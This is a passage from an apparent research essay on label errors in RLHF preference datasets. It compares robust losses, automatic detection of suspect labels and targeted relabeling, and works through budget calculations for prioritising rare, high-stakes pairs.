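| Pan and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | Flipped labels | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.057 |

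The largest gains come from tests with artificial errors, which can suit the method being tested. Xu and colleagues used a model of response features to decide which labels to flip, then used another model of response features to detect the flips. They made the task harder by giving the detector only response lengths, but human mistakes may not depend on response features in the same way. Without added errors, the method raised ranking accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate almost unchanged.

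Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments also show that a correction can reduce accuracy when it assumes the wrong kind of noise. In the 1-billion-parameter model, their corrected loss gave better ranking accuracy than ordinary DPO with 10–30% of labels flipped, but worse accuracy with 40% flipped (47.7% versus 51.9%). These flips depended on features of the pair, so the result fits the earlier calculation in which correction amplifies a systematic error.

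The tests on HH-RLHF used real labels, some of which are wrong, but nobody knows which ones. R3M adjusted only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs, far below the earlier noise estimates of 25–37%. An AI judge agreed less often with the adjusted labels than with the others, which suggests that R3M found some errors. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on the same dataset and got the best results at 0.1. Either the labels contain fewer random errors than estimated, or full correction does more harm than good.

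None of these papers breaks down its language-model results by how common a prompt is or how severe a failure would be. The closest substitute is an experiment with simulated robots, in which Bukharin and colleagues flipped the labels on the clearest choices, the pairs with the largest difference in true reward. With about a quarter of the labels flipped, one robot earned 9% of the reward it earned when trained on the true reward. The robust method R3M raised this to 21%, recovering only a small part of the loss.

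Liu suggests treating common and rare examples differently. A developer could correct the loss where many similar pairs exist and use a more cautious method elsewhere. How cautious to be would depend on which mistake would do more harm. But whatever loss they choose, developers need other evidence, such as a second rater's judgment, to tell whether a lone label that contradicts the model is a mistake or an exception.

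## Whether relabeling should go to rare, high-stakes cases

A second rater can catch a mistake that no loss function can identify, but each extra judgment costs about as much as the first. Developers could spend the same money labeling a new pair or checking any existing one. If errors on rare, dangerous prompts do the most harm, those prompts seem the best place to start relabeling. The extra labels help only if the new raters are right where the first one was wrong and correcting the labels changes the model.

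### A second label or a new example

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) simulated the choice between relabeling old examples and labeling new ones on 12 ordinary classification datasets. It flipped labels at random and trained decision trees on the noisy data. One task was to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. When labels were right 60% of the time and training started with 100 mushrooms, extra labels on those mushrooms improved accuracy more than labels on new ones. When labels were right 80% of the time and training started with 50 mushrooms, labeling new ones helped more, because even perfect labels on 50 mushrooms would leave the model with a lot to learn.

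Whether relabeling is worthwhile also depends on the price of an unlabeled example. When it was three times the price of a label, and labels were right 60% of the time, taking a majority of five labels per example beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. A model can write the two responses for most preference pairs in seconds, but dangerous responses can take much longer to find. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors eventually needed about 26 minutes to find each new failure, so a second label on a failure they had already found would have taken little time by comparison.

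Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, argue that relabeling helps most when the learner is flexible, the raters are moderately accurate and the budget is small, and that it should not be the default. In their example, a learner must work out from noisy labels that people over 65 are senior citizens. A learner that can only pick one age cutoff will land near 65 despite the mistakes, but one flexible enough to draw boundaries anywhere may make an exception for every wrong label.

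In their simulation with raters who were right 75% of the time, relabeling gave better accuracy than labeling new examples once, until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. Beyond that, single labels on new examples gave better accuracy, because there were enough correct examples for the learner to learn despite the noise. Voting improves the accuracy of the labels most when each rater is right about 73–79% of the time. The lower estimate of HH-RLHF's noise rate, 25%, corresponds to raters being right 75% of the time, which is within that range.

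A rare prompt is in some ways like a small labeling budget within a larger one. Reward models are flexible enough to fit individual labels, and a prompt with two or three similar pairs in the dataset never reaches the point where new examples help more than relabeling. By this reasoning, developers should relabel rare prompts and collect new pairs for common ones. The analogy is loose, though, because Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers from scratch, whereas a reward model starts with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining. They also gave every mistake equal weight.

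### Finding suspect labels

Developers can also use models to find labels that look wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each on a different random ordering of the data. For each pair, it subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. About 25% of the pairs had a negative average, meaning that the rejected response still scored higher on average after the models had been trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, the user asked how to study for a test, and the rater had chosen "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

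To check the votes, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate validation set, sorted by average gap into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 95.6% in the highest group. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the training data with the lowest average gaps did worse than chance on new pairs, but flipping those labels made the data useful.

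They then trained language models with the corrected reward models. Some versions flipped the lowest 10% of labels, while another softened every label whose average was negative. Some also added a margin, which trains the reward model to widen the score gap on clear-cut pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with an ordinary reward model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

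| Change to reward-model training | Harmful prompts, won / lost | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Flip lowest 10% | 66% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
| Flip lowest 10%, add margin | 59% / 6% | 28% / 16% |
| Soften suspect labels, add margin | 69% / 7% | 24% / 16% |
| Add margin only | 22% / 6% | 21% / 21% |

Correcting labels helped far more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, which is some of the best evidence that label errors matter more for safety. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the labels on harmful prompts were noisier. But Kumar and colleagues found that many of those labels reflected helpfulness, so flipping them may have helped by changing the labeling standard rather than by fixing mistakes. Harmful prompts are also common in HH-RLHF, so the result provides little evidence about rare ones.

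*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), a conference version of the work, turns the average gap directly into a soft label, σ(average gap). The pair about studying has an average gap of −5.86, so the reward model learns to give the rater's choice a probability of 0.3%. A pair with a gap near zero gets a target of about 50%, so the model learns almost nothing from it about which response is better.

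Correcting labels automatically can make the trained model worse. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including votes by six public reward models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs where most of the six disagreed with the label raised the trained model's average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while flipping those labels lowered it to 3.2. But removing only the pairs where all six disagreed also lowered it, to 3.3, even though those pairs are a subset of the ones whose removal helped. Label quality can't easily explain that result, so the safety scores may be unstable. Majority-vote removal did give the highest average reward on all four datasets tested.

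### Sending people to the doubtful pairs

A person can check a suspect label before anyone flips or deletes it. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. It ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's labels. It keeps the pairs whose labels the scores support most strongly, automatically flips the labels the scores contradict most strongly, and sends people the doubtful pairs ranked next to the flipped ones. It then trains a new reward model on the resulting data and repeats the cycle.

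With people labeling 6% of the pairs, accuracy on HH-RLHF test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. The researchers used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset and trained a language model on it with DPO. The trained model beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a model trained entirely on human labels and 52.5% for one trained with the same number of human labels on random pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, 7% of the human effort beat full human labeling by about two points. The choice of which pairs people labeled clearly mattered, at least for average quality.

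Most recent work on choosing what to label concerns new pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) picks each new pair using a running estimate of how good each response is. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favors pairs with nearly equal scores, because the model's predictions are least certain for them. Such methods may work less well with real raters than with simulated ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a test on control tasks, labeled by crowd workers, in which no method did better with selected comparisons than with random ones.

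Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, studied the choice between labeling a new example and relabeling an old one, made one label at a time. They found that the usual rule of labeling whatever the classifier is least sure about can get stuck. The least certain example may already have several labels that agree. Another label doesn't change the majority, so the classifier stays the same and the rule picks that example again.

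An alternative, impact sampling, estimates how many predictions would change if an example received each possible label, and picks the example with the largest effect. If changing an example's majority label would take several new labels, the method divides the effect by that number. Developers could adapt this to high-stakes cases by giving more weight to changed predictions on dangerous prompts. But the basic method retrains the classifier twice for every candidate, which would take a great deal of compute with a large reward model.

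### Errors that no model doubts

Selection by disagreement can flag correct labels as errors when most raters are wrong. If most raters prefer the polished but false reassurance about two medicines, the reward models learn to prefer it too, and the labels that favor the warning look suspicious. Flipping those labels would remove the only evidence for the correct answer, and sending them to another rater from the same pool would usually have the same result.

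GPT-4 disagreed with 4.4% of the labels, or about 22, in the group of 500 pairs where Wang and colleagues' ten models most strongly supported the label. Some of those may be GPT-4's own mistakes, but a developer who relabeled only doubtful pairs would miss the rest. RLTHF also checks pairs with strong agreement, but that check covers less than 0.1% of the data. If a dataset had 500 high-stakes pairs and the reward model was confident about all of them, a check of that size would include fewer than one of them on average.

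The method in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) has the same weakness during reinforcement learning, because it sends a stronger AI judge only the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. Choosing pairs by rater disagreement is no safer. Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the examples with the most mixed labels wastes effort on a few contested ones and never returns to those whose labels are unanimous but wrong. If each label independently has a 25% chance of being wrong, all three labels on a pair will be wrong about 1.6% of the time.

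Comparing a model with answers that did not come from its training labels reveals its confident errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this while collecting data for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They tested each reward model on pairs that people had carefully checked. For every pair the model got wrong, however confidently, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for AI judges to relabel, with human-checked examples as a guide. For a pair it got right with 90% confidence, they retrieved only one.

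This method can find a whole family of errors from a single example, but only if the checked set contains one. Checking a random sample of high-stakes pairs is a simple way to find one. If a misconception affects 10% of them, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one affected pair.

### Spending 2,000 extra labels

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs with one label each, 500 of the pairs are high-stakes, and each label has a 25% chance of being wrong. The developers can afford 2,000 more labels. If they add two labels to each of 1,000 random pairs and take the majority of the three, they will fix about 141 wrong labels and replace about 47 right ones with wrong ones, a net gain of 94. Only about five of the 1,000 pairs will be high-stakes, so the developers can expect to correct fewer than one high-stakes label.

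The table compares this with two ways of targeting the high-stakes pairs.

| Use of the 2,000 labels | Ordinary labels corrected (net) | High-stakes labels corrected (net) |
|---|---|---|
| Two on each of 1,000 random pairs | 93 | 0.5 |
| Two on each high-stakes pair, two on each of 500 ordinary pairs | 47 | 47 |
| Four on each high-stakes pair | 0 | 73 |

Using all the extra labels on high-stakes pairs corrects fewer labeling errors than assigning them to pairs at random, because the third and fourth extra labels on a pair correct fewer errors than the first two. It is still the better choice if an error on a high-stakes pair does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as one on an ordinary pair.

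The mixed plan corrects as many labels as random relabeling, so it is better if high-stakes errors are even slightly worse than ordinary ones. Giving each high-stakes pair four extra labels is better than the mixed plan once a high-stakes error is about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one. Both thresholds are very low when the choice is between clumsy summaries and dangerous medical advice.

In their 2014 experiments, Lin and colleagues stopped collecting labels on an example as soon as one answer had secured a majority. The same rule would save labels here. A vote of up to five on all 500 high-stakes pairs would take about 1,390 extra labels, leaving about 610 for other pairs.

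### Recognizing the high-stakes pairs

The example assumes developers know which 500 pairs are high-stakes. Even if only one in ten of the pairs they select is high-stakes, targeting still beats random relabeling once a high-stakes error is about four times as bad as an ordinary one.

Missed pairs are a bigger problem. If developers recognize only half of the high-stakes pairs, the other 250 keep about 62 wrong labels. The missed pairs may also be the ones that raters find hardest. A search for "suicide" would miss a user who asks how to give away a pet and close a bank account without using the word. An AI model that lacks information about an interaction between two medicines would fail to flag a pair that involves it, and would mislabel the pair for the same reason.

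None of these studies tests whether people or models can reliably identify high-stakes pairs. In Liu and colleagues' Skywork pipeline, AI models tag each pair with its task category, how objective the right answer is and how controversial the topic is, but not how much harm a bad answer could do. A severity tag would be easy to add, but the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study hardly distinguished severity from likelihood.

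### When raters make the same mistake

The budget example also assumes that errors are independent, as do the simulations by Sheng and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. Sheng and colleagues expected real raters' errors to be correlated.

Suppose the average noise rate on the 500 high-stakes pairs is still 25%, but raters err 70% of the time on 50 of them because of a shared misconception, and 20% of the time on the other 450. Taking the majority of five labels cuts the errors on the 450 pairs from 90 to 26 but raises the errors on the 50 pairs from 35 to 42. The net gain is 57 corrected labels instead of 73, so the money is still well spent on average. But most of the remaining errors come from the misconception, and at least three of the five raters chose each wrong label.

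### Does a corrected label change the model?

Correcting 73 labels changes only 0.07% of the dataset. In Xu and colleagues' RLTHF experiments, simply putting human corrections back in the data had almost no effect. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF had risen from 75.0% to 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. Repeating each human label four times and leaving out doubtful pairs raised accuracy to 87.7%. Repeating the labels eight times worked less well, probably because the reward model overfitted to them.

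The corrections probably had little effect by themselves because many similar pairs still had the wrong label. A rare prompt has fewer similar pairs with contrary labels, so correcting its label might have a larger effect. The effect might be smaller if the right answer is an exception to a common pattern. Labels on pairs about unrelated dangers would also reinforce one another less than the labels Shi and colleagues flipped, which all concerned the same few features.

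Developers could give the corrected pairs more weight, as RLTHF does, but that also increases the damage from the roughly 10% of five-label majorities that are still wrong. It would be sensible to verify the labels before increasing their weight, then test the model on similar prompts it hasn't seen. None of these relabeling studies reports whether extra labels on high-stakes pairs make dangerous responses rarer.

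### Experts and clearer instructions

One expert can be more accurate than a majority vote, even when raters' errors are independent. Sheng and colleagues give a formula for three raters whose accuracies are evenly spaced. If the middle rater is right 75% of the time, the best rater alone beats the vote of all three when they are right more than about 85% of the time.

In the budget example, suppose an expert is wrong 5% of the time and charges four times as much as a crowd worker. The same money buys one expert label for every high-stakes pair, and these labels correct 100 errors instead of 73. The advantage is greater where crowd workers share a misconception that the expert doesn't. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that choose a rater together with each pair, which could reserve experts for the pairs that need them.

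Collecting more votes is also a poor way to handle pairs on which careful people disagree. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that when 30% to 70% of raters prefer one response, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the share and the confidence required. Even with that estimate, the developers would have to decide which answer they want.

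Clearer instructions can settle such cases before anyone labels them. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, raters saw a guideline written for each pair. They had to use a search engine to check any fact a label depended on, and have an AI model run the code if the label depended on whether it worked. A rater who looks up the two medicines no longer has to judge the reassurance by its style. Liu and colleagues report that this protocol improved their reward models, but they didn't separately test its effect on dangerous prompts.

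Collecting more or better votes can't help when both responses are unsafe, as they are in about four-fifths of PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs. Developers then need someone to write a safe response for comparison.
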